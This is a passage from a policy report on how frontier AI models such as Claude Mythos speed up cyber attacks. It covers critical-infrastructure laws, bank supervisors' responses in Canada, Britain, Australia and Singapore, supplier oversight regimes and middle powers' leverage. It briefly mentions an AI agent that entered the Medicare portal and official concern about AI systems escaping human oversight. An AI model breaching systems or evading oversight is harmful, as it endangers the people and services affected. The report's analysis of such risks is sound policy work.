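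In November the rapid review of the Medicare breach called for greater use of AI in cyber defence. This does not contradict the advisory, which says only that agencies can manage without the most advanced models, but the emphasis had changed in less than six months. British experience supports the change. Two pilots with frontier AI helped the UK government find and fix more than 1,000 potential flaws in its systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The announcement does not state how many were serious or how many an ordinary scanner would have found, so it does not prove that agencies need a model like Mythos.

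The advisory is least convincing about software that an agency has written or commissioned, because Project Glasswing's American partners have no reason to scan it. The agency could scan it with a capable model of its own. AI might also help with monitoring. Nobody noticed the Medicare breach for weeks, and AI might have caught it sooner, although a person reading the right logs might have too.

The British cyber centre's *One does not simply defend agentically* argues that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers, because a hospital cares if an agent crashes the system it is exploring, while an attacker may not. Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI* reports that the centre's June guidance therefore recommends limiting what the AI can reach and preferably keeping it in test environments. A sensible division of labour would have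 every agency work on the basics and a central team with a strong model examine government-built software for agencies without specialists.

### Three laws for operators

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, already in force, covers 11 sectors, including energy, water, health care, communications and transport. Operators must report a cyber incident within 12 hours if it has a significant impact on an essential service, and within 72 hours if the impact is smaller. Many must also keep a risk management programme. In a serious incident the government can order a company to act and, as a last resort, send in the Signals Directorate to work on the company's systems. The Act generally excludes assets the federal government owns, so a site like the Medicare portal falls under the security policy for government agencies instead.

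Canada's Bill C-8 became law on 15 June 2026, according to the law firm BLG's guide *Critical Cyber Systems Protection Act* (2025, since updated). The first part took effect immediately and lets the government order telecoms companies to act against threats to their networks, including by dropping a supplier's products. The second part, the Critical Cyber Systems Protection Act, will require designated operators to run a cyber security programme, manage the risks from their suppliers, report incidents and obey government directions. Most of these duties will not apply until the cabinet issues an order, and many details depend on regulations that have not yet been made, according to Osler's *Canada's Bill C-8* (2026).

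The second part covers telecommunications, banking, energy, transport and nuclear power, according to Tech Newsday's *Canada advances new cybersecurity law for critical infrastructure operators* (2026). These sectors are federally regulated. The provinces are responsible for most hospitals, water systems and electricity, so the Act would not require a hospital in Ontario to fix anything.

The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is not yet law, would amend 2018 regulations that already cover energy, transport, water, health and digital infrastructure. Kennedys' *The bill reshaping the cyber security landscape (UK)* lists the additions: data centres, companies that manage other organisations' IT, businesses that control large electrical loads, and suppliers that a regulator designates as critical. Organisations would have to report a serious incident within 24 hours of learning of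 it and send a fuller report within 72 hours, even if the incident had not yet disrupted their service. Ministers could add more sectors and issue national security directions.

The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords are due to take up the bill again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Even if the bill passes this month, Compliance Hub (2026) does not expect it to have much practical effect until around 2028, because ministers still have to consult on and write the detailed rules.

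| | Australia | Canada | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Telecoms part in force; the rest awaits an order | Bill in its final stages |
| Hospitals and water | Covered | Mostly left to the provinces | Covered |
| Deadline for reporting | 12 or 72 hours | To be set by regulation, at most 72 hours | 24 hours, then 72 hours |
| Route to an AI developer | Only if it owns, runs or manages part of a listed asset | Indirect, through orders to its customers | Possible designation as a critical supplier |

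### Whether these laws reach an AI developer

The Australian Act could apply to a developer that runs a data centre holding critical data for government or infrastructure companies. It might also apply to one whose agents manage part of a power company's network, since the government's emergency powers extend to companies that manage an asset for its owner. In either case the developer would have duties because of its role in running the asset, and the Act does not cover how it trains or tests models.

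Canada can act only through the operator. It could order a telecoms company to stop using a developer's model, and a designated pipeline company will have to consider the risks of relying on one. That gives the developer a commercial reason to answer its customers' questions, but the government could not use the Act to inspect the model.

The British bill goes furthest. As introduced, it would let a regulator designate a company that supplies an essential service provider directly, if an incident affecting the supplier could disrupt the service badly enough to harm the economy or daily life. Another clause, which the government tabled in October, would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and punish those that refused, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). Smith thinks an energy company's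 use of a model could bring the developer within the law, even if the model were open-weight. That seems less likely for an open-weight model, because the energy company may have downloaded it without dealing with the developer.

Smith objects that Parliament had little time to examine the clause and that the UK cannot risk deterring American developers. She cites GovAI research that found that, compared with the US, companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU. Her complaint about scrutiny is fair. The figures are weaker evidence for her second objection, because the UK's rate was 7 per cent without any law on frontier models, and the rate in the EU, which has the strictest such law in force, was only four percentage points higher.

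A more basic problem is that all three laws are based on a relationship between the developer and an operator. If criminals used OpenAI's model against a British hospital that had never bought anything from OpenAI, the company might have no duty under the bill. The British government seems aware of this gap. In October it promised to look at reporting of near misses and at AI systems that escape human oversight. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that threaten national security.

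### Old systems, small operators and slow repairs

The Five Eyes agencies call unsupported systems "strategic liabilities". The vendor no longer writes patches for them, so faster patching does not help. Equipment in a water plant can run for decades, and the plant may not be able to stop it for an update. The operator can disconnect such equipment from the internet, but then engineers have to travel to the site for work they used to do remotely.

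Small operators often lack the staff to follow the advice. The Australian Signals Directorate expects an organisation to check its exposed services daily, analyse its logs promptly and test its backups, but a rural water company might have only one IT employee. The directorate suggests considering cloud services whose providers do the patching, which would help with a billing website but not with old pumps. Moving to these services would also make many operators dependent on the same few providers.

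Kanishka Narayan, now Britain's AI minister, told MPs in February that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill used size as "one proxy for risk" and that regulators could still bring in smaller firms as critical suppliers (Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate* (2026)). A small firm designated this way would take on new duties without getting extra staff to meet them. The regulators may be short of people too. In November a House of Lords committee said the bill fell short of the security standards the country needed and urged ministers to give regulators enough resources to enforce it (Martin's *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (2026)).

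Even a well-staffed organisation needs time to install a patch. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) expects vendors to release more patches as they find old flaws in their products. Attackers can compare the software before and after each patch to work out what the vendor fixed, then attack organisations that have not updated.

The official patching deadlines date from a time when attackers moved more slowly. Under the November 2023 version of the Essential Eight, an agency at level two has 48 hours to patch a critical flaw in an internet-facing service, but two weeks if the vendor rates the flaw lower and no working attack is known. If AI lets an attacker exploit that flaw within a day, an agency could meet the standard and still be exposed for 13 days. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio says organisations cannot "patch their way out of the problem" (Hollingworth, in *AI is ‘rapidly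 transforming’ cyber security risk, Five Eyes agencies warn*). Illumio sells products for containing intruders, so he has a commercial interest in this claim, but the possible 13-day gap supports it.

Shorter deadlines for installing patches would help, but they would make systems somewhat less reliable because staff would have less time for testing. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some in hospitals and airports. Dividing a network into segments carries less of this risk, because it limits the damage an intruder can do while staff test the patch. For example, an intruder who takes over a water company's website would still have to find a way into the systems that control the pumps.

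## Protecting banks and the financial system

Banks generally spend far more on security than water companies do. But an attack on one bank can hurt other institutions, because banks owe each other money every day, run much of the same software, and depend on customers believing their deposits are safe. Canadian authorities met the country's largest banks three days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. By mid-May 2026, authorities in Singapore, Australia and Britain had issued warnings.

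### From a software flaw to a financial crisis

Suppose an attacker uses a frontier model to find a flaw in software that several banks use to send large payments. The attacker gets into more than one bank before the vendor has written a fix. Those banks disconnect the affected systems to contain the damage, and can no longer pay what they owe. Other banks and companies were counting on that money to make their own payments that day, so some run short of cash without being attacked themselves.

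Customers and lenders then lose confidence in banks. Customers whose cards stop working wonder whether their deposits are safe, and customers of unaffected banks may withdraw money in case theirs fails too. Institutions that normally lend to banks overnight keep their cash. A bank that needs money quickly then has to sell bonds, and if many banks sell at once, prices fall and everyone who holds the same bonds loses money.

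The Bank of Canada named AI as one of three key risks, alongside global trade and geopolitics, in its *Overall assessment* (2026), part of its May report on financial stability. It warned that a cyber attack on a shared system could expose confidential data or force payments and trading platforms offline. It also described a general danger that a sudden loss of confidence can lead to forced sales and, in the extreme, a "self-reinforcing liquidity spiral", but it did not predict that a cyber attack would start one.

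When banks share a supplier, one failure can disrupt all of them at once. Suppose three banks each have a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious outage on a given day, for unrelated reasons. The chance that all three have one that day is one in a billion. If all three depend on the same cloud provider, and it has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing that day, the chance that they all go down together is at least one in 1,000. The provider may still be more reliable than any bank's own computers, so using it can be sensible for each bank even if it makes the financial system as a whole more fragile.

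Past outages offer some reassurance. The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 did not set off a financial crisis, although Wealth Professional's *OSFI and Global Risk Institute release AGILE framework flagging AI risks* reports that it cost Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft an estimated $5.4 billion. The October 2025 cloud outage described in Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* affected numerous financial firms but did not set off a crisis either.

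Both were accidents, though, and the suppliers were trying to end them as fast as they could. An attacker can attack again when the service returns, or quietly alter records. A bank that has restored its computers but cannot trust the balances on them may have to stay closed even if the central bank lends it cash, because it would still not know who owns which deposit.

The Next Web reports that Carney, who was governor of the Bank of Canada during the 2008 crisis, has compared over-reliance on a few frontier models to the concentration of risk before that crisis. The comparison fits banks' shared dependence on the same models, but it fits their potential losses less well. In 2008 banks held bad mortgage debt that they could not sell, whereas a bank that loses access to one model can often switch to another.

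### Thirty days to install a patch

A simple calculation shows why Mythos worried supervisors even though banks already had patching programmes. The time for which a known flaw leaves a bank open to attack is

exposure = max(0, P − A)

where P is the number of days the bank takes to install a patch after the vendor discloses the flaw, and A is the number of days attackers need to exploit it. Assume that the vendor releases the patch on the day of disclosure and that attackers start work then.

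If a bank patches a flaw in 30 days and attackers need 45 days to exploit it, the bank finishes 15 days before they are ready and is not exposed. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day and the bank still takes 30, it is exposed for 29 days.

| Bank's patching time | Exposure if attackers need 45 days | If they need 10 days | If they need 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | None | 20 days | 29 days |
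| 15 days | None | 5 days | 14 days |
| 3 days | None | None | 2 days |
| 1 day | None | None | None |

A large bank that halved its patching time, which would be a big achievement, would still be exposed for two weeks in the worst column. The exposure can last longer, because an attacker who finds the flaw before the vendor can use it before a patch exists. Bruce Ross, head of AI at Royal Bank of Canada, said in June that exploits can now appear as soon as someone finds a vulnerability, according to The Next Web.

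The calculation also shows why many banks could be harmed at once. Suppose ten banks run the same software and take between 10 and 30 days to patch a flaw in it. If attackers need one day to exploit the flaw, all ten banks are exposed from then until the fastest finishes patching on the tenth day. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (April 2026), a bulletin from the Canadian supervisor OSFI, warned of "near-simultaneous exploitation" of institutions that rely on periodic scans and fixed patch cycles.

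Faster patching can cause more outages, as OSFI also acknowledged. If each update had a one-in-500 chance of causing an outage, a bank that installed 12 updates a year could expect one about every 42 years, while a bank that installed 250 could expect one every two years. Banks that patch faster therefore have to speed up their testing as well. When a bank cannot patch immediately, OSFI suggests segmenting the network and restricting access.

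### Canada's response

The Canadian Financial Sector Resiliency Group met on Friday 10 April. The Bank of Canada leads the group, a partnership between government and industry whose members include the six largest domestic banks, the parent company of the Toronto Stock Exchange, the finance department and OSFI. A Bloomberg report in the Star, *Bank of Canada, major lenders met on Anthropic AI cyber risk*, describes the meeting as an exchange of information among executives, with no active or imminent threat to discuss. US officials had summoned Wall Street leaders for a similar conversation earlier that week.

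The group's members can warn each other and coordinate in an emergency, but the group cannot order a bank to install a patch. The Bank of Canada has legal powers over the operators of major payment systems, and OSFI supervises the banks. OSFI said at the time that it planned no short-term changes to its guidelines. A week later, Bank of Canada governor Tiff Macklem said that global financial systems needed to "come to grips" with the risks of models like Mythos (BNN Bloomberg, 2026).

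On 29 April OSFI emailed the chief technology, information security and risk officers of Canada's banks and insurers. Reuters later obtained a partly redacted copy through an access-to-information request. In the passages that GDN Online carries, OSFI wrote that models such as Claude Mythos "significantly compress the timeframe for effective risk mitigation", and introduced a bulletin of sound practices. This was probably OSFI's April bulletin on frontier AI, which is public and opens with almost the same phrase. If so, the redactions hide less of OSFI's advice than they seem to.

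In the bulletin, OSFI suggests that banks keep an up-to-date list of the technology behind their critical operations and use log-in methods that resist phishing. It also suggests cryptographic checks on internal messages, since AI makes it easier to impersonate a colleague. It says banks that do not use AI for defence could face a "widening capability gap" with attackers. This is a stronger push towards AI than the Australian government gave its own agencies in May.

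None of this advice is compulsory. OSFI says on its *Technology Risk Bulletin* web page that the bulletins are "not regulatory expectations" and that institutions apply them at their discretion. The guidelines behind the advice are not legislation either, but OSFI examines banks against them: B-13 on technology and cyber risk, E-21 on operational resilience (the ability to keep vital services running through a disruption), and B-10 on outside suppliers. It can demand a plan to fix weaknesses, require more capital or, in a serious case, issue a legally binding direction. A bank can therefore ignore the bulletin without breaking a rule, but it will have trouble with OSFI if its patching is too slow for B-13.

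OSFI's second bulletin, *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), covers banks' own use of AI. OSFI published it on 13 July, days after Reuters asked about the April email. OSFI could hardly have written such a detailed document in a week, although The Next Web finds the timing revealing. *Managing the AI Risks in the Financial Sector*, a note by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, advises institutions to know both bulletins because older models are still powerful enough to need controls.

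Some of the advice in the July bulletin would apply directly to an agent like the one that entered the Medicare portal. OSFI suggests giving each AI agent its own identity, only the permissions it needs and short-lived log-in credentials. It also suggests that a person approve high-impact actions and that the bank log what the agent does. OSFI wants banks to rehearse for an AI outage and keep a manual way of doing the work.

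Banks may also get help from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, which has had access to Mythos since June. OSFI's *Save the date* (2026) lists a 20-minute session for financial institutions where Rajiv Gupta, the centre's head, and an OSFI official were to explain the threats and the centre's services. Such help could be more useful to a small insurer than another document.

On 7 October Peter Routledge, the superintendent of OSFI, Canada's banking regulator, said it was considering an AI "safety code" for financial institutions. *Canada's banking regulator weighs new rules for AI risks* (Chouiekh, 2026) reports that OSFI has moved from a largely hands-off approach to considering minimum standards. Routledge mentioned Mythos and agents that work with little human oversight, and told reporters, "That's frightening". OSFI had no draft or approved timetable, but consultation could start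 as early as spring 2027.

The next day OSFI published its half-yearly risk outlook, with a news release headlined "OSFI releases fall risk update focused on frontier AI" (OSFI, 2026). In the spring, OSFI had listed AI as an area of substantial continuing work but not as a top risk. The autumn outlook covers how frontier AI can worsen cyber, technology, supplier and reputational risks, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OSFI says geopolitical, economic and AI risks have intensified for financial system* (2026). An outlook imposes no duties on banks, but it shows them what supervisors are likely to ask about.

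| Step | Who acted | What it could require of a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting, 10 April | Resiliency group led by the Bank of Canada | Nothing; members shared information |
| Email and bulletin, 29 April | OSFI | Nothing new; the advice rests on guidelines that OSFI already supervises |
| Second bulletin, 13 July | OSFI | Nothing new |
| Risk outlook, 8 October | OSFI | Nothing; it indicates supervisors' priorities |
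| Possible safety code | OSFI | Minimum standards, if OSFI adopts it |

Routledge thinks Canadian banks are generally prepared but some are ahead of others. He wants a "minimum level of safety or resilience" so that weakness at one bank does not spread to the institutions it deals with. This is a good argument for a code, because a bank that skimps on security saves money while other banks bear part of the risk.

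One objection is that a strict code could slow useful AI. The Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body, reports that several participants at an October 2025 workshop co-hosted by OSFI thought the greatest long-term risk might be failing to innovate quickly enough. The objection is partly valid for security, since OSFI urges banks to defend themselves with AI. It would apply most to a code that required lengthy approval of every new tool, and much less to one that set a maximum time for patching or required a tested fallback.

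Speed and staffing are bigger problems. Anthropic released at least two newer versions of Mythos between the April email and Routledge's speech, and several more will come out before OSFI issues a code that it only begins to consult on in 2027. Routledge said OSFI has enough people overall but needs more AI specialists, at a time when federal agencies are under pressure to limit hiring. Without them, OSFI could check that a bank has the required policy but not whether its controls would stop an attack.

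The banks themselves are paying attention to cyber security. It was among the main topics when Canada's six largest banks reported their fourth-quarter results, Chouiekh (2026) wrote on 4 December in *Cyber threats and fintech competition loom over Canada’s biggest banks*.

### Britain, Australia and Singapore

| | Canada | United Kingdom | Australia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with industry | Resiliency group, 10 April | Webinar by a market resilience group, 14 May | Nine roundtables, June and July | Meeting with chief executives; taskforce members working together since May |
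| Written warning | OSFI email, 29 April | Joint statement, 15 May | Letters in April and May | Advisory, 17 April |
| Existing scheme for simulated attacks on banks | I-CRT | CBEST | CORIE | Industry guidelines |

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates markets and firms' treatment of customers, issued its warning jointly with the Bank of England and the Treasury. The FCA says frontier models are already more capable than a skilled practitioner at cyber security, and work faster and more cheaply. The three bodies want boards to understand the risk, consider outdated systems when deciding on spending, and check their insurance. They add in a closing note that the statement is not meant to introduce new expectations.

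This resembles OSFI's approach, but the British authorities can also rely on binding rules. Banks must identify their important business services, set a maximum tolerable disruption for each and be able to stay within it. Because these rules cover disruption caused by AI, a supervisor can ask a bank whether it could still restore payments in time if an AI-assisted attack hit several systems on the same day.

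The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) had better evidence for its warning because it had examined a group of large banks, insurers and pension funds in late 2025, months before Mythos. APRA (2026) wrote to all the institutions it supervises that the group's patching schedules did not consistently keep up with the faster threat. Many boards lacked the technical knowledge to challenge management on AI and relied too much on vendors' presentations. Some institutions relied mainly on telling staff not to use unapproved AI tools and had no technical barrier to prevent it.

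APRA also sent the toughest message, threatening "stronger supervisory action" and, where appropriate, enforcement against institutions that fail to control AI risks. It can do this without a new AI law because its standards on operational risk and information security are already binding. Therese McCarthy Hockey, the APRA member who signed the letter, said institutions needed to find and patch flaws "much faster", according to IDM's *APRA Threatens Action Over AI Governance Failures*.

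In June and July APRA and the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the markets regulator, held nine roundtables with more than 600 people from over 380 organisations. Suppliers that neither regulates also took part. APRA and ASIC's *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026) turns the discussions into questions for boards. One is whether the board has already decided who may shut down a system during an attack and has tested that decision under pressure. A board that would be debating this for the first time during an incident should treat it as a priority gap.

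The roundtables also helped smaller institutions, which can rarely afford their own frontier AI specialists. Some larger firms arranged workshops for them afterwards. Cyber Daily reported that Commonwealth Bank, which has ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, promised to share what it knows with smaller lenders. These ties do not show that the bank had access to Mythos.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, sent an advisory to all financial institutions on 17 April. It covered Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model adapted for defensive work, and warned that access to such models might not stay restricted, according to Waystone's *MAS Advisory on AI Driven Threats Implications for Financial Institutions* (2026). Malay Mail (2026) reported that MAS told banks to "redouble efforts" on security and was working with Singapore's cyber agency.

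MAS then met the chief executives of major institutions and told boards to take charge of the risk themselves (Oh, *MAS, bank CEOs convene over AI cyberthreats*, 2026). On 5 May members of parliament asked whether the government had access to models like Mythos. One of them, Saktiandi Supaat, also asked whether AI-enabled attacks could be "a new class of systemic financial risk" (digital ministry, MDDI, 2026). In July MAS and the country's banking association, ABS, announced a taskforce on AI-driven cyber risk (MAS and ABS, 2026). Its members are leaders in cyber security, technology resilience and AI, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS and ABS establish taskforce to strengthen cyber and technology resilience* (2026).

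MAS has strict rules to build on. A bank must notify it within an hour of discovering a serious technology incident, and must keep unplanned downtime of each critical system to no more than four hours in any 12 months. In November 2023, after repeated outages at DBS, Singapore's largest bank, MAS barred it from buying new businesses and making non-essential IT changes for six months.

Before Mythos, all four countries had schemes or guidelines under which banks hire skilled testers to attack their systems as a real intruder would. A tester with a weaker model than the attacker's might miss a route that the attacker would find, so access to strong models matters for these tests as well as for scanning banks' code. But simulated attacks on interbank transfers fall under Anthropic's Specialized Access tier, so a Canadian or Singaporean bank might need the US government's agreement to use the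 best available tool to test its most important connections.

### The Financial Stability Board

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators from 24 countries and jurisdictions, including the United States, China and all six middle powers compared here. It makes recommendations that its members apply at home, but it cannot give orders to a bank or a developer.

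In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board identified four ways AI could threaten financial stability: dependence on a few suppliers, cyber attacks, poor models or data, and correlated behaviour in markets. Correlated behaviour can arise without an attacker, because if many investors use similar models trained on similar data, the models may all recommend selling the same assets on the same day.

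The FSB followed this in October 2025 with a report on how authorities could monitor AI in finance. It found that most authorities were at an early stage of this monitoring and lacked comparable data, including on which institutions depend on which AI suppliers. A supervisor that does not know how many banks rely on one developer's model cannot judge what would happen if the model became unavailable.

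The FSB has also published a common format for financial institutions to report operational incidents to several authorities. It would save a bank with branches in Toronto, London and Singapore from writing three different reports during an attack. Routledge expects OSFI's safety code to build on its work with the FSB, which might keep the Canadian standards close to those of other countries. But the FSB works by consensus, and its two AI reports appeared 11 months apart, while supervisors had to respond to Mythos in days.

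### Rules for outside suppliers

Under OSFI's guidelines, a bank remains responsible when a supplier fails. In B-10, OSFI expects the bank to assess a supplier before signing a contract, monitor it afterwards and plan for losing it. B-13 covers the security of the technology, and in E-21 OSFI expects the bank to identify the suppliers its critical operations depend on. OSFI applied these principles to AI in its July bulletin. It suggests that banks report heavy dependence on one AI supplier to the board, assess how easily they could replace its service, and require other suppliers to disclose whether and how they use AI.

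If six banks ask the same cloud company about its backup systems, each can judge its own risk, but none can see what would happen to Canada if the company failed all six. OSFI, Canada's bank regulator, can collect the answers, but it has authority only over the banks, not the cloud company.

The UK now supervises some suppliers directly. A 2023 Act lets the Treasury designate an outside supplier as a critical third party if its failure could harm many financial institutions at once. The first four were the European or British arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA have overseen them jointly since 13 July 2026.

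The four must follow six fundamental rules, which Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* compares to the high-level principles for financial firms. They must test themselves against disruption scenarios, assess their own resilience and report incidents in stages to regulators and affected firms. Regulators can also require a review by an outside expert, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. This oversight covers only the services that matter to the financial system. A bank that uses Microsoft's cloud must still manage its own risks from doing so.

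The EU has a larger regime under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). EU supervisors named the first 19 critical technology providers on 18 November 2025. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that they began with the registers in which financial institutions record their technology contracts. They then considered how hard each provider would be to replace and, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025), how much damage its failure could do, how important its customers were and how many relied on it. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* lists IBM, Bloomberg, Orange and Tata Consultancy Services among those designated.

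EU supervisors can demand information, inspect a provider and recommend changes. A provider that refuses to provide information or allow an inspection risks daily fines of up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide revenue, for up to six months. If it rejects a recommendation, national authorities can, as a last resort, order banks to suspend or stop using its service. This threat is not very convincing against a large cloud company, because moving a bank's systems elsewhere could take years and might itself disrupt payments.

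### Whether any AI developer is on the lists

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among the four companies Britain designated as critical third parties to its financial system, or among the EU's 19. The EU's list still had 19 companies when Britain announced its own in July, according to Katten's *HM Treasury designates four critical third parties to the UK financial system*.

Google, Microsoft and Amazon all develop AI models, but the British and EU authorities designated their cloud companies because they supply financial firms. British regulators can use the regime to ask Google Cloud how it would keep a bank's systems running, but not to inspect how Google DeepMind trains Gemini or to delay the model's release.

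In January 2026, the British Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster. This went further than the July list, which dealt with cloud providers. The Treasury can add others at any time, since the law sets no limit on their number, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*.

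Designating OpenAI or Anthropic would make sense if banks used its models for work they could not interrupt, such as checking payments for fraud. Once designated, the developer would have to prepare for outages and report them to regulators. Designation would be hard to justify if banks used the models mostly to summarise documents, because an outage would only be a nuisance. Regulators also have to work out how much banks depend on a developer when they use its models through Amazon's or Google's cloud, because the banks' contracts may be with the cloud company.

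Designation would do little against the danger that started the discussion in April, because a criminal can attack a bank with a model the bank has never bought. It also could not have kept Claude Fable 5 running in June, because Anthropic had to obey the US government. At best, regulators would have made Anthropic and its banking customers rehearse a sudden loss of access.

### What banks can ask of developers

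In a statement quoted by The Next Web, OSFI says it focuses on how institutions manage the risks of using the technology, "not the technology itself". The main limit on every prudential supervisor discussed here is that it has authority over financial institutions but not AI developers. OSFI can make a bank patch faster, but it cannot make Anthropic postpone a model or OpenAI monitor its agents. A Canadian bank must also tell OSFI about a serious cyber incident within 24 hours, and a Singaporean bank must tell MAS within one hour. OpenAI had no such duty and waited about 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach.

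Supporters of the current approach reply that banks can write the missing duties into their contracts. A bank could require a developer to report security incidents within a day, give notice before it changes a model, accept audits and help the bank switch to another developer. Courts can enforce such a contract, unlike the memoranda governments have signed with the same companies. Large banks also pay well, so a developer has a reason to consider their terms.

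The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) found limited evidence that banks' contracts covered audits, model updates, incident notices or changes to data handling. Some institutions relied heavily on one provider for several uses of AI, and few had tested how they would replace a critical provider. APRA now expects contracts to give banks enough insight into a model's behaviour, material changes and performance problems.

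Better contracts would still leave gaps. Much of the AI that banks use is built into other companies' software, so a bank may have no agreement with the developer. For this reason, OSFI suggests requiring suppliers to disclose their use of AI, and APRA wants banks to map their suppliers' suppliers. A contract also cannot override an American export order or restrain criminals who use the same model.

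Royal Bank of Canada is large enough to negotiate, while a small credit union will probably have to accept a developer's standard terms. Small institutions could ask for better terms together, though APRA and ASIC point out that Australian banks may first need an exemption from competition law. Supervisors could also make certain terms, such as an incident-notice clause, a condition for using AI in any critical operation. A developer that rejected the clause could not then supply AI for those operations to any bank in the country, and the credit union would get the same clause as Royal Bank without negotiating.

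## Bargaining power, alone and in coalitions

Middle powers have been trying to agree on common conditions, much as a supervisor sets one condition for every bank, so that a developer has to deal with several governments at once. Their chances of success depend on what they have that a developer or the US government wants.

### What a middle power can offer or withhold

| What the country controls | How quickly withholding it works | What withholding it costs | Whom it moves |
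|---|---|---|---|
| Market access | Weeks for a temporary block, years for a new law | Users and businesses lose a tool they rely on | The company |
| Data centres and energy | Two years or more, because it mainly affects future sites | Lost investment | The company |
| Chip-making inputs | Months for memory chips, years for machines | Lost exports and probably American retaliation | Mainly Washington, and the company through its chip suppliers |
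| Public contracts | Days to months | Worse or dearer public services | The company, slightly |
| Research talent | Years | Researchers may leave | The company, slightly |
| Testing skill | Weeks | The government learns less about new models | The company, and occasionally its home government |

Market access gives countries much more bargaining power when they pool it. Australia has about 28 million people, but the six countries compared here have roughly 320 million, nearly as many as the United States. Together with the EU's 450 million, they would form a market that no frontier developer could sensibly leave. But a joint threat to block a product is believable only if each country has a law that allows it to block the product.

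Data centres give a country less influence over existing models than over future investment. Europe has roughly a tenth of the operational AI computing power of the United States, according to Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey. A European government that shut down a data centre might interrupt local services, but it could hardly stop an American developer from training its next model. A government can ask for more before construction, when the company still needs land and a grid connection. But the A$21.6 billion that Anthropic offered Australia would be hard to refuse, and other countries would accept it on terms easier for the company.

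In theory, middle powers' strongest leverage is their supply of chip-making inputs. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung made about four-fifths of the high-bandwidth memory for AI chips in 2025, and OpenAI announced that October that the two aimed to supply its data centre programme with 900,000 wafers of memory a month. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, the policy researcher Anton Leicht agrees that such countries have real leverage but thinks using it would be "economically suicidal". The United States could retaliate in kind by cutting off the light source for ASML's best machines, which comes from San Diego.

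Japan's experience supports his argument. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime labour, Japan tightened controls on exports of three chip-making chemicals to South Korea. Samsung and SK Hynix kept their factories running, South Korea developed other suppliers, and Japanese chemical companies lost business. Japan finished lifting the controls in 2023.

Governments can easily withhold public contracts, but these are small. Australia's plan for AI in its public service costs A$225.2 million over four years, and only part of that could go to foreign developers. At more than US$500,000 a day, OpenAI's search of its old records for incidents would cost as much as a year of the plan in less than three months. A government contract is probably worth more to a developer as a recommendation to other customers than as revenue.

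A government cannot order researchers to stay, so offering talent works better than threatening to withhold it. Skill in testing models is also mainly something to offer, but it brings results sooner. Specialists criticize a developer's model for free just before its release, and they learn about the model by testing it. Even so, Britain's testing work did not win it an exemption from the export-control order of June 2026.

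### From London in April to Evian in June

In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, promised to work more closely with France, Germany and Canada, but the four countries are not known to have set up a joint body before she left the government in July. Britain and Germany agreed to collaborate on understanding and managing the risks of advanced AI in the AI Security Institute's *UK-Germany Joint Statement on advanced AI safety and security*. Even when the two governments agree about a risk, they still have to persuade the developers of the leading American models to reduce it.

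The hosts of the G7 summit at Evian in June invited 12 technology executives, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). Canada, Britain and Japan are G7 members, but Australia, South Korea and Singapore are not. Days before the summit, the US government had cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models. French president Emmanuel Macron welcomed US recognition that frontier models could be dangerous, but called the cutoff a "strictly nationalist" reaction (Capacity's *AI bosses caution G7 frontier models are too dangerous to ignore*).

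G7 leaders promised closer ties on AI and discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. The National reports that the partners could be countries or companies and would use advanced models to strengthen their cyber defences. People familiar with the talks presented the scheme as a way to stay ahead of China. German chancellor Friedrich Merz hoped for intensive coordination with Washington but said Europe needed to catch up.

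Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis instead suggested a US-led alliance to set rules for AI at a closed-door lunch with Trump and other leaders, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. The lunch produced nothing binding. Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead such a coalition. His agreement was in tension with his warning at Davos about negotiating with a hegemon from weakness, but it was also realistic, because a coalition without Washington could not have restored anyone's access that week.

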